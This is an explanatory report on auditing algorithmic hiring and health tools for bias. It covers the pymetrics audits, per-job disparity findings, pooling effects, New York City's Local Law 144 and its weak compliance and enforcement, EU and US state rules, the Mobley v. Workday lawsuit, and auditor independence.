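In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) checked whether pymetrics did this. The company funded the audit through a grant to Northeastern University and paid in full before the auditors delivered their findings. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, though the paper states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results. The auditors received the code for seven models the company had built for clients, and full data for one of them.

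The auditors found that the code calculated the impact ratio correctly and that the models did not use race or sex as inputs. They also tried and failed to get the process to release a biased model by giving it manipulated data about a client's employees. The main weakness was that the software let data scientists release a model without testing it. To prevent this, pymetrics required them to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions, which a colleague then reviewed. The auditors thought this was reasonable and concluded that pymetrics had passed.

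The auditors had agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule or test combinations of race and sex. They did not examine whether the games predict good work, or audit the company's yearly checks on models already in use. They also could not tell whether the bias group resembled the people who would apply for a particular job.

Pymetrics' own researchers had studied about 400,000 real applicants for 60 jobs. The average impact ratio for Black candidates compared with white candidates was 0.93. They published averages across all the jobs and for broad types of work, but not the result for each job. The ratios had a standard deviation of 0.10, so if they followed a bell curve, about one job in ten would have fallen below 0.8.

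### The same company's models, job by job

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained pymetrics' records from December 2018 to December 2022. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Under their agreement, pymetrics could have confidential information removed but could not veto the findings.

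The researchers treated a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. Across all the applications pooled together, the models recommended 58.3% of those from white applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was therefore 0.90, well above the threshold.

They then tested each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. A position showed adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

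| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact, before correction | Adverse impact, after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to the positions in the previous column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

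To allow for so many comparisons, Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which is less strict than the Bonferroni correction. It ranks the results from the least to the most likely to arise by chance, then finds the last result in the ranking for which:

probability of a gap this large by chance ≤ (rank / number of tests) × 0.05

That result and all those ranked before it count as significant. The method is designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of the significant results, or roughly four of the 82 positions.

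Comparing Hispanic and Black applicants helps check whether small numbers explain the result. Fewer applicants identified as Hispanic than as Black, yet only six positions showed adverse impact on Hispanic applicants.

The failures were also large. If the models had recommended Black applicants for the 82 positions as often as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their 39,986 applications would have advanced, an average gap of about 29 percentage points. For Black and Asian applicants together, about 40,000 more applications would have advanced, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*.

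The researchers had no race data for 60% of applicants, partly because employers decide whether pymetrics may ask, and they had no names from which to infer race. They expect their figures to understate the total harm, which is probably true of the number of people affected. But the percentages could be too high or too low, because people who state their race may differ from those who don't.

The missing data also make real gaps harder to detect. An average position would have only about 86 Black and 342 white applicants who stated their race, so a position that showed no adverse impact may just have had too little data.

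The study does not establish why models failed in use after passing the company's tests. One plausible reason, which Wilson and colleagues could not rule out, is that applicants for a particular job, such as one in finance, may play the games differently from the past players in the bias group. Pymetrics told those auditors that it replaced any model that failed its yearly checks.

The study does not show that any employer broke the law. The researchers could not measure how well the models predicted good work, or whether a less discriminatory model was available. Their results also come from one company with an unusual method, so they may not apply to tools that read CVs. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

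### How pooling hides a gap

Suppose a company uses one vendor's models to fill two kinds of job, and 500 people from each group apply for each.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 300 of 500 (60%) | 400 of 500 (80%) | 0.75, against A |
| Office job | 400 of 500 (80%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 0.75, against B |
| Both jobs | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 1.00 |

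Both models fail the four-fifths rule, and each gap is very unlikely to be due to chance (z is about 6.9). The gaps cancel out when the results are pooled, but the warehouse model's higher selection rate for group B does not help someone from that group who wants an office job.

Pooling can hide a gap even when no job favours the other group. Suppose ten jobs, each with its own model, attract equal numbers of applicants. Nine of the models select 60% of both groups, while the tenth selects 60% of A and 30% of B. The tenth has an impact ratio of 0.50, but the pooled rates are 60% and 57%, which give a ratio of 0.95. This is closer to what happened at pymetrics, where about nine in ten of the positions tested showed no adverse impact on Black applicants.

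The Uniform Guidelines allow pooling results across employers that use the same tool in the same way. But pymetrics usually trains a separate model for each job, so combining its clients' results mixes different tools. Bommasani and colleagues point out that official guidance on New York City's audit law still appears to tell auditors to merge such data.

### People rejected everywhere they applied

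If two employers both use pymetrics, an applicant who fails the first employer's test is less likely to do better on the second's, because pymetrics reuses a person's game results for up to 330 days. In a few cases, different employers used the same model, so the second application was certain to get the same score.

Of the 35,712 people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendations, compared with 4% of the 522 who applied to exactly ten. The 4% figure represents only about 21 people.

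Some people would be rejected everywhere even if the decisions had nothing to do with each other. If s₁ to s_k are the shares of applicants that k positions recommend, the chance of rejection from all of them would be:

(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s_k)

The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If four positions each rejected that share independently, about 3% of people would be rejected by all four (0.418⁴), but 10% were. Bommasani and colleagues' baseline uses the actual rejection rate for each position, and the observed rate of rejection by every position was higher than this baseline for every number of applications.

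They argue that independence is a realistic baseline because it fits the results of Kline and colleagues, who sent fictitious applications to 108 large companies. This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their applicants to be about equally attractive, so the companies had little reason to agree on whom to reject. Real applicants differ in ability, and good employers would sometimes reject the same person even if they used completely separate methods. The excess rejections at pymetrics may therefore partly reflect differences between applicants, which the researchers could not measure.

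The researchers also had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of 1,000 applicants, and got results for 939. At least 52 models recommended each applicant, but people don't apply for every job. When the researchers limited each person to positions linked to their real applications through shared applicants, the person needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if rejections were independent.

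An audit of one employer's model cannot detect this problem, because each rejection may look reasonable on its own. The people affected also may not share a protected trait.

### Are shared algorithms worse than separate ones?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that shared algorithms do less harm than critics fear. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether employers use one algorithm or many. Someone the first employer ranks second may be the next employer's first choice, once the person ranked above them has taken a job.

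If two employers each hire one of three candidates, each candidate has a one in three chance of not being hired, whether the employers share one ranking or use separate ones. With a shared ranking, a candidate is not hired if they come last, which happens in two of the six possible rankings. With separate rankings, a candidate is not hired in 12 of the 36 possible combinations.

The effect on groups depends on how biased the algorithms are. If every available algorithm ranked some group at the bottom, sharing one would be more dangerous than using separate ones, which might disadvantage different groups. But if no algorithm had such extreme bias, a shared one could not exclude a whole group, while separate ones still might. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when all the decisions come from one algorithm. The pymetrics study supports this, since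 one company's records covered 156 employers.

They take two other objections more seriously. Several algorithms with different information may together find good candidates whom a single shared algorithm would miss. A shared algorithm may also keep rejecting people it has underrated, so the mistake is never discovered. Combining many algorithms into one could solve the first problem in theory, but collecting all the information might cost too much.

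The argument about a fixed number of jobs is a good answer to the claim that shared algorithms increase unemployment, but less of an answer to someone who is rejected for every job because of a trait irrelevant to the work. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a decent algorithm would consider new credentials and recent performance. At pymetrics, however, applicants had to wait up to 330 days to replay the games. To measure the harm, researchers would need to follow rejected applicants and see whether they find work with employers that use other methods.

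### When the system predicts the wrong thing

A system can also pass an audit because it is tested against the wrong target. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra care, using past health spending as a stand-in for illness. They had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Less money had gone to Black patients than to equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

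An audit of the algorithm's accuracy would have missed this because the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* notes. Its predictions were accurate for spending but did not correctly reflect how ill patients were.

The four-fifths rule would not have detected this bias either. Obermeyer and colleagues found that correcting it would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, figures that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also cites. Black patients made up 12.3% of the sample, so even before any correction the algorithm selected them about 1.5 times as often as white patients. An auditor who looked only at selection rates might have concluded that the algorithm favoured them. The disparity appeared only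 when the researchers compared patients who were equally ill.

These results come from one algorithm at one medical centre, a limit that the researchers acknowledged, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. The researchers later made the algorithm fairer and more accurate by having it predict a better target, such as the number of active chronic conditions. An auditor therefore needs data on something closer to the system's real purpose than the variable it predicts.

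Pymetrics' models have a similar weakness. They predict how closely an applicant resembles employees the client considers good. If managers overrate people like themselves, a model could meet the four-fifths rule and still choose the wrong people within each group. Wilson and colleagues saw a confidential presentation on whether the games work and urged the company to publish the results.

### What recruiters do with a recommendation

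The model's output is only part of the hiring decision. Suppose a tool recommends 50% of applicants from group A and 50% from group B, so its impact ratio is 1. Recruiters then interview 90% of the recommended applicants from A, 70% of those from B, and no one the tool didn't recommend. The interview rates are 45% and 35%, a ratio of 0.78, so the process fails the four-fifths rule even though the tool passes.

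A large experiment suggests that recruiters often don't correct a biased tool. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI or one programmed to be fair. The participants were equally likely to follow either AI. If they had been detecting and rejecting unfair advice, they would have followed the discriminatory AI less often.

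The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that the fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not eliminate it. Participants largely ignored the AI's advice (EU Policy Lab, 2024), which helps explain why some bias remained, since people who mostly follow their own judgment will keep many of their own biases. This is one experiment, and recruiters who screen thousands of real applications may rely on a tool more heavily.

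Other research gives mixed results. Bommasani and colleagues cite studies in which following an algorithm's recommendations led employers to better or less traditional candidates, and one in which people who used algorithmic recommendations discriminated more than people who decided alone. In other work they cite, recruiters with fewer applications to read shortlisted between 18% and 31% of the applicants an algorithm had ranked in the bottom half. A low score may therefore end an application at one company and have much less effect at another. Pymetrics' records end with the recommendation, so they cannot show which happened.

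### What auditors miss when they see only outputs

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need access to the model itself, and the pymetrics audit illustrates some of the reasons. An auditor with access only to outputs could have submitted invented game results and recorded the scores. Submitting the same results under different names would have shown no difference in scores, because a pymetrics model does not use names. The auditor could also have compared real players' scores by race and sex, but would have needed records of both.

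Wilson and colleagues could check more because they had the code and, for one model, the data. They could see which inputs the model used and confirm that every route through the code led to the bias test. They also learned that staff could release a model without running that test, which they could not have learned from outputs alone.

The auditors also found a potential problem in the data that an outsider would not have known to check for. Some groups had missing game results more often than others, and pymetrics filled the gaps with the median for all players. This could distort the bias test if groups play differently. The auditors filled the gaps in other ways and repeated the test, and the model still passed at the cut-offs pymetrics used.

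Access to the code was not enough either. It showed that pymetrics carried out its bias test correctly, but the disparities appeared only in records of the models' results for real applicants.

A company can also make a system look fairer under audit than it is in ordinary use. Wilson and colleagues assumed that pymetrics was acting in good faith, although they also watched one of its data scientists train, test and release a model. Brookings, a US research institute, examined early hiring audits and concluded that auditing alone will not produce accountability.

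### Records that would answer the question

To find out whether a hiring system is fair in use, an auditor would need records of real applications for each job:

- the version of the model that scored each application, and the score;
- the applicant's race, sex and other protected traits, held separately from the data that recruiters see;
- what the recruiter decided, and whether the recruiter had seen the score;
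- who got the job, and how well they did it by a measure that the auditor has checked for bias;
- an anonymous code that links one person's applications to different employers.

Even these records would not show how rejected applicants would have performed. An employer could find out more by sending a random sample of the rejected applicants to recruiters who cannot see the scores. Suppose a tool rejects 1,000 people from each group, and recruiters review 100 from each. If they judge 15 from A and 30 from B suitable, the tool has probably rejected about 150 suitable people from A and 300 from B. Recruiters may be biased too, so the employer should hire some of these people and compare their work with that of the people the tool recommended.

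The auditor would also need the code and training data to find the cause of any gap, and would have to repeat the analysis as the model or the applicants change. Few outsiders can get this much access. Bommasani and colleagues got their data only because pymetrics agreed to share it, and they worry that their findings will discourage other companies from sharing data. They suggest that legislators consider giving researchers a right to data on hiring algorithms, similar to the access that the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to provide.

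## Do legal duties to audit change what organisations do?

Pymetrics could have refused to let anyone study its models. A legal duty to audit removes that choice. Supporters argue that this matters most for employers with something to hide, who are the least likely to volunteer. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, a research institute's comment on New York's draft audit rules, says the aim is to make employers account openly for how their systems treat actual applicants. Publishing the results should also give companies a reason to fix bad figures before others see them. Microsoft, IBM and Face++ all improved their face-analysis products after researchers published the products' error rates, though no law required that audit.

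Critics argue that a legal duty to audit may produce only paperwork. The company picks the auditor and often the data, then advertises the result as proof that its tool is fair, which is known as "audit washing". An auditor can also try several sets of data and report the one with the smallest gaps between groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) discusses both dangers. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, and they want stricter audits rather than fewer audits.

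### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best test of these arguments. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of employers' response to the law, describes it as the first in the world to make companies conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

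Under the law, an employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the city's rules do not require the employer to provide one.

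The audit must include impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It does not cover age or disability. The auditor compares selection rates if the tool selects people, or the share of each group that scored above the median if it gives scores. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might be breaking others.

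Scoring above the median can be a poor guide to who gets an interview. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 people from each of two groups, and 500 in each group score above the median. The published ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 200, and 140 of them are from group A and 60 from group B, the ratio of interview rates is 0.43.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. An employer that gives a tool's score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight can therefore decide that the law does not apply.

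Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 over a year. But an employer that publishes a low ratio may give a rejected applicant evidence against it. If the city rarely investigates, the cheapest option is to conclude that the tool is not covered and publish nothing.

### How many employers complied

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Job seekers would have struggled to find some of these, because employers put them in different parts of their websites.

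Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, until November 2024, and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had published one. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, but the law doesn't cover all of that software, so the gap between the two percentages overstates how many broke the law.

Nobody outside a company can tell whether a missing audit is illegal. The employer might not use such a tool, might use one in a way that falls outside the law's definition, or might be ignoring its duty. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Ben Fichter, whose firm has audited tools for a few dozen vendors, said many employers were arguing that the law didn't cover their tools because the tools didn't entirely replace human judgment, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI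 in Hiring Falls Short* (2024).

Groves and colleagues (2024) studied the public comments on the draft rules and interviewed fewer than 20 people who worked with the law, including auditors. According to Gerchick and colleagues' summary of the study, industry lobbying helped narrow the definition of a covered tool, and auditors had trouble getting the data they needed. Auditors also worried that the law was open enough to interpretation that a company could choose favourable results. The interviews are good evidence of how the law can fail, but there were too few to show how often it does.

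### What the published audits contain

Most published impact ratios look good. Wright and colleagues collected 13 distinct reports containing 386 ratios, 96% of which were above 0.8. Yet Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of their 116 audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. Both results can hold because each audit contains many ratios. If every ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, an audit with 20 ratios would have a 56% chance of including at least one below that level.

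Missing data make even the good ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and several audits had more applicants with unknown details than with known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If x applicants have no recorded group, the selection rate for any one group lies between two limits:

selected / (applied + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

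Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 430 of 1,000 from group B, so the ratio of B's selection rate to A's is 0.86. Another 200 applicants did not state their group. If all 200 belong to B and the tool rejected them, B's rate falls to 36% and the ratio to 0.72. If all 200 belong to B and the tool selected them, the ratio rises to 1.05.

In the worst case, 70% of the ratios in the published audits that had enough information for this calculation could have been below 0.8. The figure drops to 28% if people with missing details are spread across groups in the same way as everyone else. A reader of a typical audit still can't rule out a substantial gap.

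Some audits provide very little information about the tool. The law permits invented "test data" when an employer has too few real records, and 16% of the reports used it. At least one auditor produced applicants' scores with a random-number generator, so the results could not show whether the tool was fair.

The law also lets auditors combine several employers' records, which can hide a bad result for one job. An employer may post an audit that includes no data on its own applicants. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue's hiring tools that appear to include results from the same analysis.

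Comparing one year with the next is also difficult. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, and some of the successors appeared to reuse data from the same period. Employers also replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so the earlier figures would have been lost if the researchers had not saved them.

### Enforcement before and after 2026

Vilda Vera Mayuga, who then ran the department that enforces the law, told the city council that her agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). The agency had received few complaints and no new resources for the job, and it preferred to educate employers.

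The New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 in December 2025. The city had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while state auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The auditors also made test complaints to the city's public helpline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the right department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

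The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers complied. Applicants might not have known that a tool had rejected them, and those who did complain might have contacted the wrong office.

The city denied there was evidence of widespread non-compliance, but accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to examine audits more closely and to ask employers for demonstrations of their tools. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, although this was the change most likely to affect an employer that publishes nothing.

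By late 2026 the department had more capacity to enforce the law. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division under Sam Levine, a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises existing laws. Much of the department's early activity has concerned prices and subscriptions, so it is too soon to tell whether employers will feel more pressure to audit.

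### Duties in Europe, Colorado and California

The main duty falls on the provider that develops a tool under the EU's AI Act, and on the employer that uses it under New York's law. Providers of high-risk systems, which include hiring software, must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The 2026 amendments delayed these duties for hiring systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

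A provider may need to know people's race or health to find such a bias, and European data protection law normally restricts the use of that information. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems. The provider can use the data only if this is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not work. It must limit access to the data, avoid sharing them with other organisations and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Data on sex and age do not have this special protection, so providers face fewer obstacles when testing for bias related to either.

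| | New York City | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to check for bias | A yearly audit | Examination of the data behind high-risk systems | No general duty for employers to test |
| Who does the checking | An independent auditor | The provider, for hiring systems | Whoever the employer chooses |
| Traits | Sex, race and ethnicity | Those on which EU law forbids discrimination | Those that state employment law protects |
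| Publication of results | On the employer's website | Not required | Not required |

The European approach covers more traits than New York's and lets the authorities demand a provider's documentation and data, but applicants won't normally see the results. Providers of hiring systems also assess their own compliance.

California's rules on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, give employers an incentive to test for bias. Courts may consider whether an employer tested, how good and how recent the testing was, what it found and what the employer did about it. Testing can therefore help an employer's defence, but it does not guarantee success. An employer that found an impact ratio of 0.76 and did nothing might be worse off in court than if it had not tested. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reported in July that state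 lawmakers were also advancing bills to require testing.

Colorado planned to offer a stronger reward. Its 2024 AI Act would have required yearly impact assessments from companies that use AI in important decisions such as hiring, and presumed that companies that complied had taken reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The state postponed the Act, then replaced it in 2026 before it took effect. The new law, due to start in January 2027, is narrower and relies mainly on notices to the people affected. There is therefore no evidence on whether the presumption would have persuaded employers to look for bias.

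### Mobley v. Workday

Lawsuits can cover traits and companies that an audit law leaves out. Consumer Reports' *New Research* mentions a tutoring company that settled with the EEOC after the agency accused it of using software to reject women over 55 and men over 60. An audit under Local Law 144 would not have tested for this because it does not compare age groups.

The most important current case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company in 2023 after employers that used its system rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, which could make a vendor liable for decisions that its customers say they make themselves.

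In June 2026, Workday argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply to it. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that Judge Lin called the argument "odd" because it seemed to expose the company to the laws of every other state and country instead. *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software* (Sunil, 2026) reports that she then refused to dismiss the disputed claims, which included disability discrimination and violations of California employment law. The ruling allows the claims to continue but does not establish that Workday discriminated.

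More than 15,000 people have joined the part of the case about age. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to stop the plaintiffs from suing on behalf of potentially millions of other applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports the company's arguments that employers make the decisions, that each employer configures the software differently, and that there is no evidence Workday's AI features scored most of the people who joined.

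Workday also points out that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. Testing the software's effect would require comparing how often similar applicants of different ages succeeded at employers with the feature on and at those with it off.

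That comparison may be impossible with the records in the case, which contain no ages. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. After more than three years, the lawsuit has put more pressure on a vendor than Local Law 144 has, but it has not produced the figures a good audit would.

### The end of employers' demographic reports

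Those figures may become harder to obtain. On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to end the yearly reports in which employers count their workers by race, ethnicity and sex, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026). Companies with at least 100 employees and federal contractors with at least 50 had to file these reports. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) explains that the reports grouped workers into ten broad job categories.

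Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, argues that companies have used the figures to make hiring and promotion decisions by race and sex, which is illegal. She adds that the agency can still subpoena data when it investigates an employer. Karla Gilbride, the agency's general counsel under President Biden, replies that investigators used the reports to decide which employers to examine. A subpoena is a poor substitute because the agency needs to suspect an employer before sending one.

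The reports count employees, so auditors could never get applicants' selection rates from them. Without the reports, however, auditors can no longer compare a company's workforce with official totals for similar companies, and employers have one less reason to ask people for their race and sex. If fewer employers ask, more audits will have the gaps in race and sex data that already make New York's ratios so uncertain.

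The list of groups in Local Law 144 also comes from the federal form. Once employers no longer have to fill in that form, the city may need to write the categories into its own law to prevent disputes about which groups an audit must cover.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

New York's rules bar auditors who helped to develop or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the company beyond the audit fee. But the fee can influence the auditor, because a client who dislikes the result can hire someone else next year. Three firms, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting and BABL AI, produced 56% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues found. One auditor marked tools as having "passed" various standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

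That pattern doesn't prove that the auditor was lenient, since a company with a bad result may stop using the tool and publish nothing. Pollution audits provide better evidence. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories ordinarily chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of the readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

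A city could assign and pay auditors in the same way, although rechecking their work would be less straightforward because bias is harder to measure than smoke. Raji and colleagues have proposed an oversight board that would accredit AI auditors and help them get access. Accreditation could exclude people who test random numbers, but it would do less about a competent auditor who fears losing a client, unless the board also controlled who got the work.

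Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers file every audit with the enforcing agency in a standard format, and that the agency keep them all in one public place. This would save outsiders hundreds of hours of searching and prevent companies from quietly replacing old results. Researchers would still need the underlying records to check the figures.

### Testing whether audit duties reduce disparities

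None of these studies measured whether Local Law 144 changed anyone's chance of getting a job. A researcher could compare the same employers' vacancies in New York and other cities, before and after July 2023. Suppose the average impact ratio for Black applicants rose from 0.78 to 0.86 in New York and from 0.79 to 0.83 elsewhere. The law's estimated effect would be the difference between the two increases, 0.04. This estimate would be too low if employers had improved a tool they use nationwide, because applicants in the other cities would benefit too.

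The comparison has to include all applicants, whether or not a tool screened them. An employer could respond to the law by switching off its software and going back to human recruiters, who might be more or less biased than the software. Published audits would not show the resulting change in bias.

An experiment would give a clearer answer. The city could choose employers at random for inspection, warn them in advance, and collect confidential hiring records from them and from a similar group that it neither warned nor inspected. If impact ratios vary between employers as much as they did between the 60 jobs that pymetrics' researchers studied, the city would need about 175 employers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an average improvement of 0.03. Gerchick and colleagues found audits from only 31 organisations, so most of the sample would have to be employers that have never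 published an audit.
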